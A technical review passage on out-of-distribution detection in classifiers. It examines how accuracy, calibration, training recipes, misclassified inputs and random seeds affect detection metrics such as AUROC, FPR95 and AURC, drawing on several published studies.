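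Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, had already reported that some detectors nearly fail on one classifier but do best on another. They tested nine detectors on 45 classifiers with various architectures, and also counted it as an error when a detector accepted a known input that the classifier had misclassified. Krumpl and colleagues then showed that such reversals also happen when only the training recipe changes.

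### Calibration is a weak guide too

Calibration was only weakly related to detection. MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 have high ECEs as well as poor detection, but over all the pooled results ECE and AUROC had a correlation of only −0.17. Krumpl and colleagues found that this correlation again came mostly from adversarial training, where it was −0.33. It was −0.09 for contrastive learning and −0.07 for the improved recipes, and it was not significant for the augmentation recipes.

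A model's expected calibration error (ECE) can be a poor guide to both its accuracy and how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs. The timm training recipes C1 and D give nearly the same accuracy (79.8% and 80.0%) and average AUROC (83.1% and 83.5%), but their ECEs are 22.1% and 3.0%.

### Beyond ResNet-50

Using a single architecture removes the confound but makes the results less general. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and many detectors were developed on such networks. Krumpl and colleagues added a test of four vision transformers, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detecting outliers. Performance again fell most for detectors that reshape activations, and fell less for GRAM and k-nearest neighbours. Four networks are too few to show whether accuracy and detection are correlated among transformers.

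*How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) compared far more models, 296 vision transformers with varied training settings, and found mixed results. Among those trained only on ImageNet, accuracy had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.88 with detection of NINCO outliers using the maximum logit, so the more accurate of two networks was also the better detector in about 94% of pairs. Stronger augmentation and dropout tended to improve both accuracy and detection, so changing the recipe doesn't always reverse the relationship.

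Vision transformers may need more regularisation than a ResNet-50 when ImageNet is their only training data. If so, the same ingredient could correct overfitting in a vision transformer but over-regularise a ResNet-50. The choice of ingredients may also matter. Müller and Hein's collection included 74 networks fine-tuned from CLIP with varying amounts of MixUp and label smoothing, among other settings, and accuracy generally predicted detection poorly in that group.

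Müller and Hein's results also qualify Krumpl and colleagues' advice to prefer distances between features for networks trained with modern recipes. They compared networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K that others had fine-tuned at two learning rates. With Mahalanobis distance, most networks fine-tuned at the lower rate had an FPR95 near 0% on synthetic outliers, while all those fine-tuned at the higher rate had an FPR95 of at least 30%. Some of the networks that detected these outliers poorly were among the most accurate in the collection, with accuracies above 84%.

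*Mahalanobis++* (2025) traces part of this sensitivity to feature length. It compares two transformers fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. The more accurate one had a very different distribution of feature lengths, and rescaling all feature lists to the same length before scoring improved its detection but not the other's. A distance-based score can therefore depend on the training recipe, as ReAct does, even though it was steadier across Krumpl and colleagues' ResNets.

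### What happens to the earlier correlations

Galil and colleagues' correlation of 0.65 remains useful for a rough choice within a similarly varied collection of classifiers when MSP is the score, and Krumpl and colleagues' results don't refute it. Their results do show that a change in training can raise accuracy without improving detection, as CutMix does. However, they tested only one network for most recipes, so small differences between recipes could come from the seed.

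Training an undertrained network for longer can improve both accuracy and out-of-distribution detection, even though adding CutMix to a well-trained ResNet-50 improves one at the expense of the other. Vaze and colleagues' training experiments are therefore also compatible with the new results, because much of their early improvement came from training a small network for longer with a better schedule. For the contrastive MoCo v3 networks in Krumpl and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.6% and average AUROC from 84.1% to 85.6% as training increased from 100 to 1,000 passes through the data.

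## How misclassified inputs create part of the correlation

In this section, accuracy means in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Detection AUROC compares outliers with all ID inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong. Detectors based on confidence often give low scores to both misclassified inputs and outliers. A more accurate classifier misclassifies fewer inputs, so its AUROC can be higher even if it is no better at recognising unknown classes.

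### Splitting AUROC by correctness

Let a be the classifier's accuracy. Let C be the AUROC for separating correctly classified known inputs from outliers, and I the AUROC for separating misclassified known inputs from the same outliers. A random known input is correctly classified with probability a and misclassified with probability 1 − a, so

AUROC = a × C + (1 − a) × I

In the example from the first section, the known inputs scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the outliers scored 0.7 and 0.5. Suppose the classifier gets only the input scoring 0.6 wrong. Both correctly classified inputs score above both outliers, so C is 100%. The misclassified input scores above one of the two outliers, so I is 50%. With an accuracy of 2/3, the formula gives 83%, the same as counting all six pairs.

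Rearranging the formula shows the effect of accuracy:

AUROC = I + a × (C − I)

If C is 20 points higher than I and both stay fixed, each extra point of accuracy adds 0.2 points of AUROC. The same formula applies to covariate-shifted pictures of known classes if a benchmark counts them as known inputs, but a is then the accuracy under shift.

Higher accuracy raises AUROC with C and I fixed only if newly corrected inputs also start to score like the other correct ones. Suppose a better classifier labels the third input correctly but still gives it a score of 0.6. Accuracy rises to 100%, but the AUROC stays at 83% because no score has changed. C falls from 100% to 83% because the correct group now includes a low-scoring input. Such a change in scores is plausible for maximum softmax probability (MSP), because classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right. It is less plausible for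 a score that has little to do with the predicted label.

### Three detectors compared

Krumpl and colleagues measured C and I for the ResNet-50 networks in their study of training recipes. The first three rows of the table give the averages for three detectors. The other rows show the results of applying the formula to these averages at accuracies of 76.19%, which the original recipe reaches, and 80%.

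| | MSP | k-nearest neighbours | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, correct inputs against outliers | 90.72% | 89.13% | 89.67% |
| I, misclassified inputs against outliers | 67.70% | 83.96% | 89.66% |
| Correct against misclassified inputs | 84.75% | 63.15% | 50.03% |
| Calculated AUROC at 76.19% accuracy | 85.2% | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| Calculated AUROC at 80% accuracy | 86.1% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Gain from higher accuracy, in points | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

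The gain is largest for MSP, which is also the best of the three at separating the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. GRAM does no better than chance at this. Its scores for known inputs hardly depend on whether the classifier labels them correctly, so misclassifying fewer of them doesn't help it.

These are averages over 56 networks and four categories of outlier, so the calculation is an illustration, not a prediction for any one network. At the networks' average accuracy of about 75%, it gives an overall AUROC of 87.8% for k-nearest neighbours, close to the measured value of 87.93% that Krumpl and colleagues report separately.

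MSP has the highest AUROC of the three on correct inputs but the lowest on all known inputs. If C and I stayed the same, it would overtake k-nearest neighbours only above 91% accuracy, and GRAM only above 95%. This may be one reason MSP looks more competitive on easy datasets, where classifiers make few mistakes.

### How much of the correlation this explains

A difference in AUROC between two classifiers can come from their accuracies or from changes in C and I. Writing Δ for the difference between the classifiers and a bar for the average of their two values, the formula gives

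ΔAUROC = Δa × (C̄ − Ī) + ā × ΔC + (1 − ā) × ΔI

The first term is the part due to the share of misclassified inputs. The other two reflect how well the detector separates outliers from each kind of known input.

Krumpl and colleagues found an average gap of roughly 10 points between C and I across all 21 detectors. In the adversarial training example from the previous section, accuracy fell by about 20 points and average AUROC by about 14. With a 10-point gap, the classifier's additional mistakes account for only about 2 of those 14 points. Most of the fall must therefore come from detectors separating outliers less well from both groups of known inputs. For MSP, which has a gap of 23 points, the same loss of accuracy would lower AUROC by about 4.5 points.

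The effect also depends on the training recipe. In networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, C and I were nearly equal for every detector, so reducing the share of mistakes barely raises AUROC. The extra accuracy from these recipes thus does little to offset any harm they do to C and I.

Krumpl and colleagues also found that C and I both rise and then fall as accuracy increases, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87 between them. They conclude that a detector that works on correctly classified inputs generally works on misclassified ones too. Some of this correlation arises because C and I use the same outliers, so anything that lowers the outliers' scores raises both. On the network with the original recipe, all 21 detectors separated misclassified inputs from outliers significantly better than chance, which is better evidence that detectors do more than find the classifier's mistakes.

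### Classifiers trained on wrong labels

An earlier paper, *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024), reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It studied how out-of-distribution detection changes when some of the training labels are wrong. Wrong labels lower accuracy without changing the training images, so the experiment also covers a wide range of accuracies.

The researchers trained classifiers with clean and noisy labels on small images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on photographs of clothing from shopping websites. Between 9% and 40% of the noisy labels were wrong. Some noisy versions contained real mistakes by annotators or automatic labelling. Others contained artificial mistakes at the same rate, either spread evenly over the classes or following the real pattern of confusion between them. Including the clean versions, there were 22 sets of training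 labels. The researchers trained three architectures on each set, with three seeds, and saved every network at two points in training, which gave 396 classifiers. They then tested 20 detectors on seven sets of outliers, including digits, satellite images and food. The test labels were always clean.

Even 9% of wrong labels lowered the median AUROC for CIFAR-10 classifiers by more than 5 points. AUROC was positively correlated with accuracy, most strongly for MSP and generally less so for detectors that use earlier layers of the network. But I, which measures how well a detector separates misclassified known pictures from outliers, had a correlation with accuracy below 0.2 for every detector. The median I for MSP was about 50%, so MSP was often no better than chance at separating them, however accurate the classifier was. Only four detectors had a median I of at least 60%: GRAM, Mahalanobis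 distance, a version of Mahalanobis distance that uses every layer, and ViM, which combines energy with a measure of unusual features.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues use these results to explain the correlation. A detector with a high C and a low I does well when the classifier makes few mistakes and worse when it makes more. For example, if C is 85% and I is 50%, lowering the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 40% reduces AUROC from 81.5% to 64%. They argue that people who recommend training a better classifier to improve detection, as Vaze and colleagues did, overlook this weakness.

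The explanation is arithmetically correct, but it doesn't account for all of their data. According to Krumpl and colleagues, the strong correlation in that study came almost entirely from C, which rose with accuracy. The classifiers also differ in dataset and architecture, and an easy dataset can raise both accuracy and C.

Different kinds of wrong labels affected detection differently even when accuracy was about the same. On CIFAR-10 with 17% of the labels wrong, the best network for the maximum logit reached an AUROC of 88.8% with real mistakes and 78.0% with evenly spread ones. If accuracy is equal, the difference must come from C or I. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that real mistakes cluster on certain classes and images, so a network can learn to give those lower confidence, whereas evenly spread mistakes lower its confidence everywhere.

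The supplement to *A noisy elephant in the room* compares how well the detectors find outliers with how well they find the classifier's mistakes. Sixteen of the 20 were better at finding mistakes, though four of them less consistently. GRAM and the two versions of Mahalanobis distance were better at finding outliers, and ViM was not clearly better at either. However, GRAM and the version of Mahalanobis distance that uses every layer worked well with only one of the three architectures, a ResNet-18. With the other two, their AUROC was often below 50%.

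Humblot-Renaux and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in a more realistic setting. They fine-tuned some pretrained ResNet-50 networks on half the species in a collection of bird photographs and others on half the aircraft models in a collection of aircraft pictures, and used the remaining classes as outliers. All 20 detectors were poor at separating misclassified pictures from the outliers, and the value of I moved towards 50% as the share of wrong labels increased.

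Krumpl and colleagues acknowledge that their results differ. Among their ResNet-50 networks, accuracy had only a weak or non-significant correlation with AUROC, C and I, and MSP's average I was 68% instead of about 50%. The two studies are compatible because ImageNet networks trained on the usual labels are very different from small networks trained with up to 40% of the labels wrong. Misclassified inputs affect the correlation most when classifiers differ widely in accuracy and the detector relies on confidence. Both conditions are more common in broad comparisons that use MSP than in a choice between two modern classifiers.

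### Finding errors or finding new classes

Whether a low I is a fault depends on what the detector is for. Suppose a classifier with 80% accuracy receives 1,000 known inputs and 100 outliers, so it mislabels 200 of the known inputs. Detectors X and Y each flag all the outliers and 150 known inputs. The classifier mislabelled the 150 that X flags but correctly labelled the 150 that Y flags.

| | Detector X | Detector Y |
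|---|---|---|
| Outliers caught | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Known inputs flagged | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong labels among the 850 accepted inputs | 50 (5.9%) | 200 (23.5%) |

At these thresholds, X and Y score the same on a standard test of outlier detection because each produces 150 false alarms. Someone who wants to avoid acting on wrong labels would much prefer X.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that detectors should be judged by the classifier errors they catch. Researchers who work on outlier detection commonly say they want to stop classifiers from failing silently, but then test whether a detector can recover an "outlier" label that doesn't depend on whether the classifier failed. This label is also hard to define under covariate shift. If a classifier of apes and bears is given a picture of a breed of ape that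 was missing from its training data, people may disagree about whether the picture is an outlier, but they can check whether the classifier called it an ape.

They propose the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) as their main measure, where lower is better. It is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all possible thresholds, from accepting everything to accepting almost nothing. A classifier can lower its AURC by making fewer errors or by ranking them lower in confidence than its correct predictions. In one of their comparisons, ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to predict errors, had a better AUROC for finding errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than confidence values averaged over runs with dropout. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout method had the lower AURC on both datasets.

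Jaeger and colleagues compared detectors on ordinary test data, several covariate shifts and new classes. The table gives the AURC of two scores for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test data | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Corrupted pictures | 28.9% | 31.2% |
| With outliers from CIFAR-10 | 31.2% | 31.8% |
| With house numbers as outliers | 53.3% | 54.4% |
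| With outliers from TinyImageNet | 32.1% | 27.0% |

Across all the datasets tested, MSP or its dropout version was the best or close to the best on everything except new classes. Methods from outlier detection research did best mainly on new classes that were far from the training classes, and this advantage mostly disappeared on nearer ones. A detector that beats MSP in tests with new classes can therefore do worse than MSP for someone whose inputs are mostly blurred or from a new camera.

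The same study found a numerical problem that affects MSP in accurate classifiers. Computers usually store probabilities with limited precision, so very high confidences round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer with 98.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for finding errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. Jaeger and colleagues warn that this also affects published outlier-detection results for vision transformers. Highly accurate networks tend to be the most confident, so rounding could make accuracy look like a weaker predictor of detection than it is.

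### The case for keeping the goals apart

A biologist searching wildlife photographs for a species missing from the classifier's list has a different goal. Flagging a badly lit deer that the classifier calls an elk is a false alarm for her, and if a detector flags every difficult deer, the new species will be hard to find among the false alarms. Li, Lu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to separate the two cases by distinguishing uncertainty about which known label is right from uncertainty about whether any known label is right. A picture can be hard to classify because it is ambiguous between two known classes, which is no evidence that it shows a third. On this view, MSP's low I is a real defect, and a correlation between accuracy and AUROC that comes from it is weak evidence about how well a detector recognises new classes.

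Outlier labels also have the practical advantage of staying the same for every classifier, whereas the set of errors changes. As Jaeger and colleagues point out, a change that adds some easily recognised errors can raise a classifier's AUROC for finding errors while making it less accurate. Their AURC avoids this problem by including accuracy in the result, which makes it unsuitable for testing whether accuracy predicts something else.

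For tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues propose a compromise: leaving out the known inputs that the classifier got wrong, so that flagging them neither raises nor lowers the detector's score. For AUROC, this means reporting C alone, which would move MSP from last to first among the three detectors in Krumpl and colleagues' averages. Leaving out these inputs removes the direct effect of the classifier's error rate, but it hides how often a detector confuses difficult known inputs with new classes. Reporting C and I separately avoids both problems and requires only the test labels, not new experiments.

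### Rejecting both kinds of input

Many users want to reject both misclassified inputs and outliers, but one may matter more to them than the other. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) treats this as a joint task in which the user sets how much each kind of rejection matters. The choice of detector can depend on that setting. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) reports that methods that detect outliers better often do worse on the joint task. It also reports that the ranking of methods changes with the share of outliers, where the outliers come from, and how harmful it is to accept a misclassified input relative to an outlier.

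A more recent proposal is to stop asking one score to do both jobs. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use one score to detect outliers and another to detect likely errors, each with its own threshold, and accept an input only if it passes both. They measure the result by precision, the share of accepted inputs that are known and correctly labelled, and recall, the number of such inputs divided by all known inputs. The two combine into

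F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Detector X in the example above has an F1 of 86.5% and detector Y has 70.3%, although they are equally good at finding outliers.

In one comparison, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with CutMix was better at detecting handwritten digits as out-of-distribution than one trained in the ordinary way, but worse at ranking its own errors. Ordinary training scored better on the measure that combines the two tasks. Across the wider benchmark, adding a specialised outlier score to MSP helped considerably with far outliers but only slightly with near ones.

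Li, Sha and colleagues report the best F1 over all pairs of thresholds, which guarantees part of the advantage of using two scores. Setting one threshold low enough to accept every input turns off that score, so the pair can't have a lower best F1 than either score alone. In practice, people must choose the thresholds before they know which outliers will arrive, so some of the benefit may be lost.

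Accuracy also limits this measure directly. A detector that rejected every outlier and every error, and nothing else, would have a precision of 100% and a recall equal to the classifier's accuracy a, so its F1 would be 2a/(1 + a). That is 88.9% for a classifier with 80% accuracy and 94.7% for one with 90%. When the goal is to accept correct answers and reject everything else, a more accurate classifier therefore has a higher maximum F1, even if it is no better at recognising new classes.

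## Why classifiers with equal accuracy can differ widely in detection

In this section, accuracy means ID accuracy unless stated otherwise. Under the formula in the previous section, two classifiers with the same accuracy can differ in detection AUROC only if they differ in C or I, which measure how well correctly classified and misclassified known inputs, respectively, separate from outliers. Both can vary widely. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained the same network ten times with different seeds. Accuracy hardly changed, but the AUROC of one detector ranged over 50 points.

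### What counts as a small change

Summarising this result as "a small change in a network's parameters can ruin detection" would be ambiguous, because the change could mean retraining the network with a new seed, retraining it with a slightly different setting, or slightly altering the learned weights without retraining. A new seed or setting is a small change to the training procedure, but it may produce very different weights.

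Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that a tiny change to one initial weight can alter a network's predictions almost as much as a different random seed. Jordan trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 with the same seed, but multiplied one weight in one of them by 1.001 before training. After 128 epochs (passes through the training data), the two networks gave different labels to 5.14% of the test images on average, compared with 5.19% for pairs trained with different seeds.

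Experiments that vary the seed therefore compare separately trained networks, so they do not show whether a small change to the learned weights affects detection. Testing that requires comparing neighbouring epochs of a single run, or perturbing or compressing a trained network.

### Ten seeds with nearly the same accuracy

Szyc and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and MobileNets, a smaller kind of network, on CIFAR-100. The ResNets averaged 92.73% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.27 points, and the MobileNets averaged 74.75% with a standard deviation of 0.31 points. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest AUROC over ten seeds, in points. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of training examples around an input with the density around its neighbours.

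| Detector | ResNet, house numbers | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | MobileNet, house numbers | MobileNet, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 50.0 | 24.1 | 23.0 | 4.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.4 | 8.4 |
| LOF | 27.8 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Maximum logit | 4.8 | 1.3 | 17.4 | 1.9 |
| Energy | 4.8 | 1.3 | 18.0 | 2.1 |
| MSP | 3.3 | 1.3 | 15.1 | 1.0 |

When the ResNet's outliers were house numbers, k-nearest neighbours was the best of the seven detectors for one seed and the worst for another, so someone who trained only one network could have reached either conclusion.

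The small differences in accuracy can't explain these ranges, because even if C were 100% and I were 0%, one point of accuracy would change the AUROC by only one point. The choice of outlier pictures doesn't explain them either. When Szyc and colleagues kept the networks fixed and drew 100 random sets of 10,000 outliers, each detector's AUROC varied by only 0.5 to 1.5 points.

Much of the variation in accuracy between seeds may also be noise from the finite test set. Jordan trained 60,000 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs and compared their accuracies on two halves of the test images. The quarter of networks that scored best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of accuracy would be 0.03 points with unlimited test images, compared with 0.15 on the actual test set. Picking the seed with the highest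 test accuracy therefore improves accuracy very little, and seeds differ too little in true accuracy for it to be much use in predicting detection.

Accuracy varies more between seeds under shift. For 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimated a standard deviation of 0.03 points on ordinary pictures and 0.18 to 0.26 points on three covariate-shifted sets. Networks that did well on the set of sketches did no better than others on ObjectNet, another of the three. These differences are real but well below one point, so accuracy under shift is far more stable than many of the AUROCs in the table.

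Other properties can vary as widely as detection. One is certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that no small alteration changes the label. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 points in this measure over ten seeds, with a gap of 83 points between the best and the worst.

### Seeds on ImageNet

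Networks trained on small images might be unusually unstable, so results from larger images are also useful. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five DenseNet-121 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. The table gives the lowest and highest results, with wildlife photographs as outliers.

| Measurement | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
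| ID accuracy | 74.25% | 74.46% |
| AUROC with MSP | 86.2% | 87.3% |
| AUROC with ODIN | 88.4% | 90.3% |
| FPR95 with MSP | 55.7% | 61.0% |
| FPR95 with ODIN | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Here the AUROCs differ by only one or two points. But on one set of outliers, the FPR95 of the RankFeat detector ranged from 46.6% to 84.7% across five networks. RankFeat, which removes the dominant pattern from a network's features before scoring, was better than energy on one network and worse on two others. So seeds can cause very large differences on ImageNet too, but only with some detectors.

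If the ResNet-50 networks in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of recipes vary about as much as these DenseNets, the seed could explain a one-point difference in MSP's AUROC but not a 15-point one. For a detector like RankFeat, even a large difference would have to be checked with repeated runs.

Fang and colleagues attribute the variation to the many separate minima of a network's training loss. Each seed leads to a different minimum. All the minima have a low loss on known inputs, but their loss on outliers differs. The researchers averaged the logits or features of several networks before applying the detector, which improved detection and made it less variable.

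They also give a theoretical argument for averaging, based on the model that Miller and colleagues used to explain the linear relationship between ID accuracy and accuracy under shift. The shifted inputs in that model still belong to the two known classes, so the proof applies to labelling under covariate shift. The support for using averaging to detect unknown classes comes from the experiments.

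### Small changes to the training procedure

"ResNet" is a family of designs, and programmers adapt it to small pictures in different ways. Szyc and colleagues trained three publicly available versions with 101 or 110 layers on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Accuracy | Maximum logit, house numbers | k-nearest neighbours, house numbers | Maximum logit, CIFAR-100 | LOF with cosine distance, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
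| A | 94.50% | 88.99% | 92.54% | 88.20% | 78.72% |
| B | 93.64% | 80.05% | 93.61% | 86.78% | 86.82% |
| C | 92.91% | 70.13% | 88.94% | 84.12% | 83.36% |

With the maximum logit, the more accurate versions were also the better detectors, but a difference of 1.6 points in accuracy accompanied a difference of almost 19 points in AUROC on house numbers. With LOF, the most accurate version was the worst detector. There is only one network of each version, so the random seed may explain part of these differences. It is unlikely to explain all 19 points, since the maximum logit's AUROC varied by only 4.8 points over ten seeds of the deeper ResNet.

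In another experiment, the researchers pooled the training and test images and randomly re-split them ten times. The ResNets' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but their AUROC on house numbers varied by 11.7 points with k-nearest neighbours and 8.8 with the maximum logit. For the MobileNets, every detector's AUROC on house numbers varied by more than 10 points.

One result from these splits looks odd. With CIFAR-10 pictures as outliers, the maximum logit's results on the MobileNets varied by 16.1 points across splits, compared with 1.9 points across seeds. The standard deviation across splits was 6.8 points, close to the largest possible for ten results in that range. This suggests that the results fall into two separate groups, perhaps with two or three splits scoring far above the others. Some training sets may really produce much better detectors, but an error in a few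 runs, such as training pictures ending up in the test set, would produce the same pattern.

Szyc and colleagues also varied data augmentation, a larger change that usually affects accuracy too. Yet two of their ResNets had almost the same accuracy, although one was trained on images with missing patches and the other on images blended by MixUp.

| | Missing patches | MixUp |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.3% | 89.4% |
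| AUROC with MSP | 85.6% | 88.6% |
| AUROC with k-nearest neighbours | 61.2% | 84.4% |
| AUROC with the maximum logit | 87.7% | 51.3% |
| AUROC with energy | 87.7% | 29.1% |

The outliers are house numbers. With the energy score, the MixUp network did much worse than chance, rating most house numbers as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 pictures. With k-nearest neighbours, it beat the other network by 23 points. So we can't use their equal accuracy, or the results from any single detector, to decide which of these networks detects outliers better.

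Accuracy was still informative about detection across the full range of augmentations. With CIFAR-100 as outliers and the maximum logit as the score, the ResNets trained with five of the six augmentations ranked in the same order by accuracy and by AUROC. The exception was MixUp, which ranked third by accuracy and last by AUROC.

### Testing the explanation from scarce data

Szyc and colleagues suggest that retraining changes feature-based detectors more than it changes the classifier because the classifier only has to find boundaries between the classes, while a feature-based detector has to model how the examples of each class are distributed. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training pictures per class for about 2,000 features. A covariance matrix for 2,000 features has around two million separate entries, which are difficult to estimate from so few examples.

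This fits the ResNet results, where k-nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis distance and LOF all varied far more than the output-based scores. It fits the MobileNet results on CIFAR-100 less well. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training pictures per class, so scarcity should be a greater problem for the MobileNets, although ResNet's features have more dimensions. But with the MobileNets, k-nearest neighbours varied by 23 points on house numbers, less than half as much as with the ResNets, and the maximum logit varied more than LOF.

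The results for text contradict the explanation more clearly. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language network, to sort news articles into world news, sport and business, and used science and technology articles as outliers. Over eight seeds, accuracy was 97.49% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.1% | 35.7 points |
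| Energy | 72.5% | 23.2 points |
| Maximum logit | 72.6% | 23.2 points |
| k-nearest neighbours | 79.2% | 14.8 points |
| LOF with cosine distance | 78.1% | 11.2 points |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.1% | 8.3 points |

This order is almost the reverse of that for the ResNets. MSP varied most, even though it doesn't model the distribution of the features. The text experiment shows the same instability as the image experiments but doesn't support Szyc and colleagues' explanation for it, although they say that it leads to the same conclusions.

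Scarce data also can't by itself explain why detection differs between seeds. All ten ResNets learned from the same pictures, so the detectors always had the same examples to model. Scarce data could make a detector more sensitive to changes in the features, but something else must cause those changes.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, isolated the effect of limited data by keeping the network fixed and resampling only the examples to which the detector compares new inputs. For a score based on the distance to the nearest class average, they found that the main part of the resulting standard deviation is about

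σ(u) / √n

where n is the number of examples in the class and σ(u) is how widely these examples spread in the direction of the new input. For 5,000 examples this is about 1.4% of the spread, and for 500 it is about 4.5%. The formula worked well on pictures of skin lesions, where the classes had between 80 and 4,693 examples. Replacing each class's count with the average count reduced R² from 0.92 to 0.28.

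Such small errors in the class averages are unlikely to change an AUROC by tens of points. But the formula doesn't cover k-nearest neighbours or the covariance matrix in Mahalanobis distance, which is harder to estimate than an average.

Scarce training data can make Mahalanobis distance less effective. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared it with ODIN on 16 pairs of known and outlier datasets. Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC on 12 pairs with all the training data, and on only three with a tenth of it. The researchers attribute this drop to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix. But the smaller training sets also reduced the classifiers' accuracy, from 79% to 37% on CIFAR-100, so the features had changed too.

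### Where outliers land among the features

Another possible explanation is that training hardly constrains how a network represents inputs it wasn't trained on. Suppose a network has two features and labels each input by the sign of the first. All known inputs of one class are at (3, 0), and all those of the other are at (−3, 0). The loss depends only on where these inputs are, so two training runs could put the outliers in different places and still have the same accuracy.

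| | Outliers in run 1 | Outliers in run 2 | AUROC with MSP | AUROC with nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case X | (3, 5) | (3, 0) | 50% in both runs | 100%, then 50% |
| Case Y | (0, 5) | (3, 5) | 100%, then 50% | 100% in both runs |

In case X, the outliers differ only in the second feature, which the classifier ignores. The classifier is as confident on them as on the known inputs in both runs, but their distance from the nearest training example drops from 5 to 0. In case Y, the outliers stay far from the training examples, but they move away from the boundary between the classes, and the classifier's confidence on them rises to the level of the known inputs.

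The ResNets resemble case X and BERT resembles case Y. Unlike the explanation from scarce data, this one allows either kind of detector to be the unstable one. It also fits a more general finding, which *Measured or Real?* (2026) attributes to D'Amour and colleagues, that equally accurate training pipelines can produce classifiers that behave differently. But this explanation is only a sketch. Testing it would require tracking the positions of the same outliers across seeds and checking whether movement along features that the last layer ignores accounts for the changes in AUROC.

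### Neighbouring epochs

The best evidence about smaller changes to learned weights comes from Szyc and colleagues, who saved a network after every epoch of one training run and stopped training once the training loss had not fallen for ten epochs. Accuracy was nearly constant towards the end, but with house numbers as outliers, the AUROCs fluctuated so much that the choice of final epoch could change which detector ranked first. On the other CIFAR dataset, the AUROCs were much steadier and the ranking of the detectors did not change.

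Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Average of Pruning*, likewise found that detection varied sharply in the final stage of training. They also found that it could get worse once the training error was close to zero. To address both problems, they average the network's weights during training, which smooths out the fluctuations, and prune the network, which removes redundant features that they blame for the later decline.

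Networks saved at neighbouring epochs are much more closely related than networks trained from different seeds, because one develops directly from the other. But training updates the weights many times in an epoch, and they may have changed considerably even if accuracy hasn't. These fluctuations therefore show that detection can change over a short stretch of training, but not how small a change in the weights is enough to cause this.

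### Training for longer

Detection can also decline steadily over longer training. Tajwar and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 for between 50 and 500 epochs, with three networks for each duration. Accuracy kept rising with more epochs, but the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers fell beyond 200 epochs. The AUROC also varied much more than accuracy among the three networks. Each duration had its own learning-rate schedule, so the experiment compares networks trained with different settings, not one network at different points in its training.

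Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) followed individual networks through training in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*. They fine-tuned BERT and two related language networks, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on film reviews, newsgroup messages and other texts, using three seeds, and saved them at several points between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps. The classifiers had converged after 3,000 steps, but further training made detection worse for every combination of network and detector except Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa. FPR95 worsened more than AUROC.

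The loss on held-out known inputs did not rise even after 20,000 steps. Developers often stop training when this loss rises, so here they would have had no warning that detection was getting worse. Colombo and colleagues recommend stopping early, but choosing the best point requires another signal, such as detection performance on a held-out set of outliers.

Vaze and colleagues found that longer training improved detection, but they started from undertrained networks. They also used unknown classes from the same dataset as outliers, whereas house numbers look very different from CIFAR-10 pictures. More training therefore probably helps detection while a classifier is still learning its classes, but can harm it afterwards.

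### Altering finished weights

None of these studies tests how small random changes to a trained classifier's weights affect detection. As for accuracy, Jordan infers from work on quantization, which compresses a network by storing its weights less precisely, that one can typically change every weight in a trained network by more than 0.1% without losing accuracy.

Detection may not be equally robust, because it depends on different comparisons. A classifier's label changes only if another class overtakes the top one. AUROC changes whenever a known input and an outlier swap places in the ranking by score. If an alteration moves every score by at most ε, two inputs can swap only if their scores were within 2ε of each other, so

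change in AUROC ≤ share of known–outlier pairs with scores within 2ε

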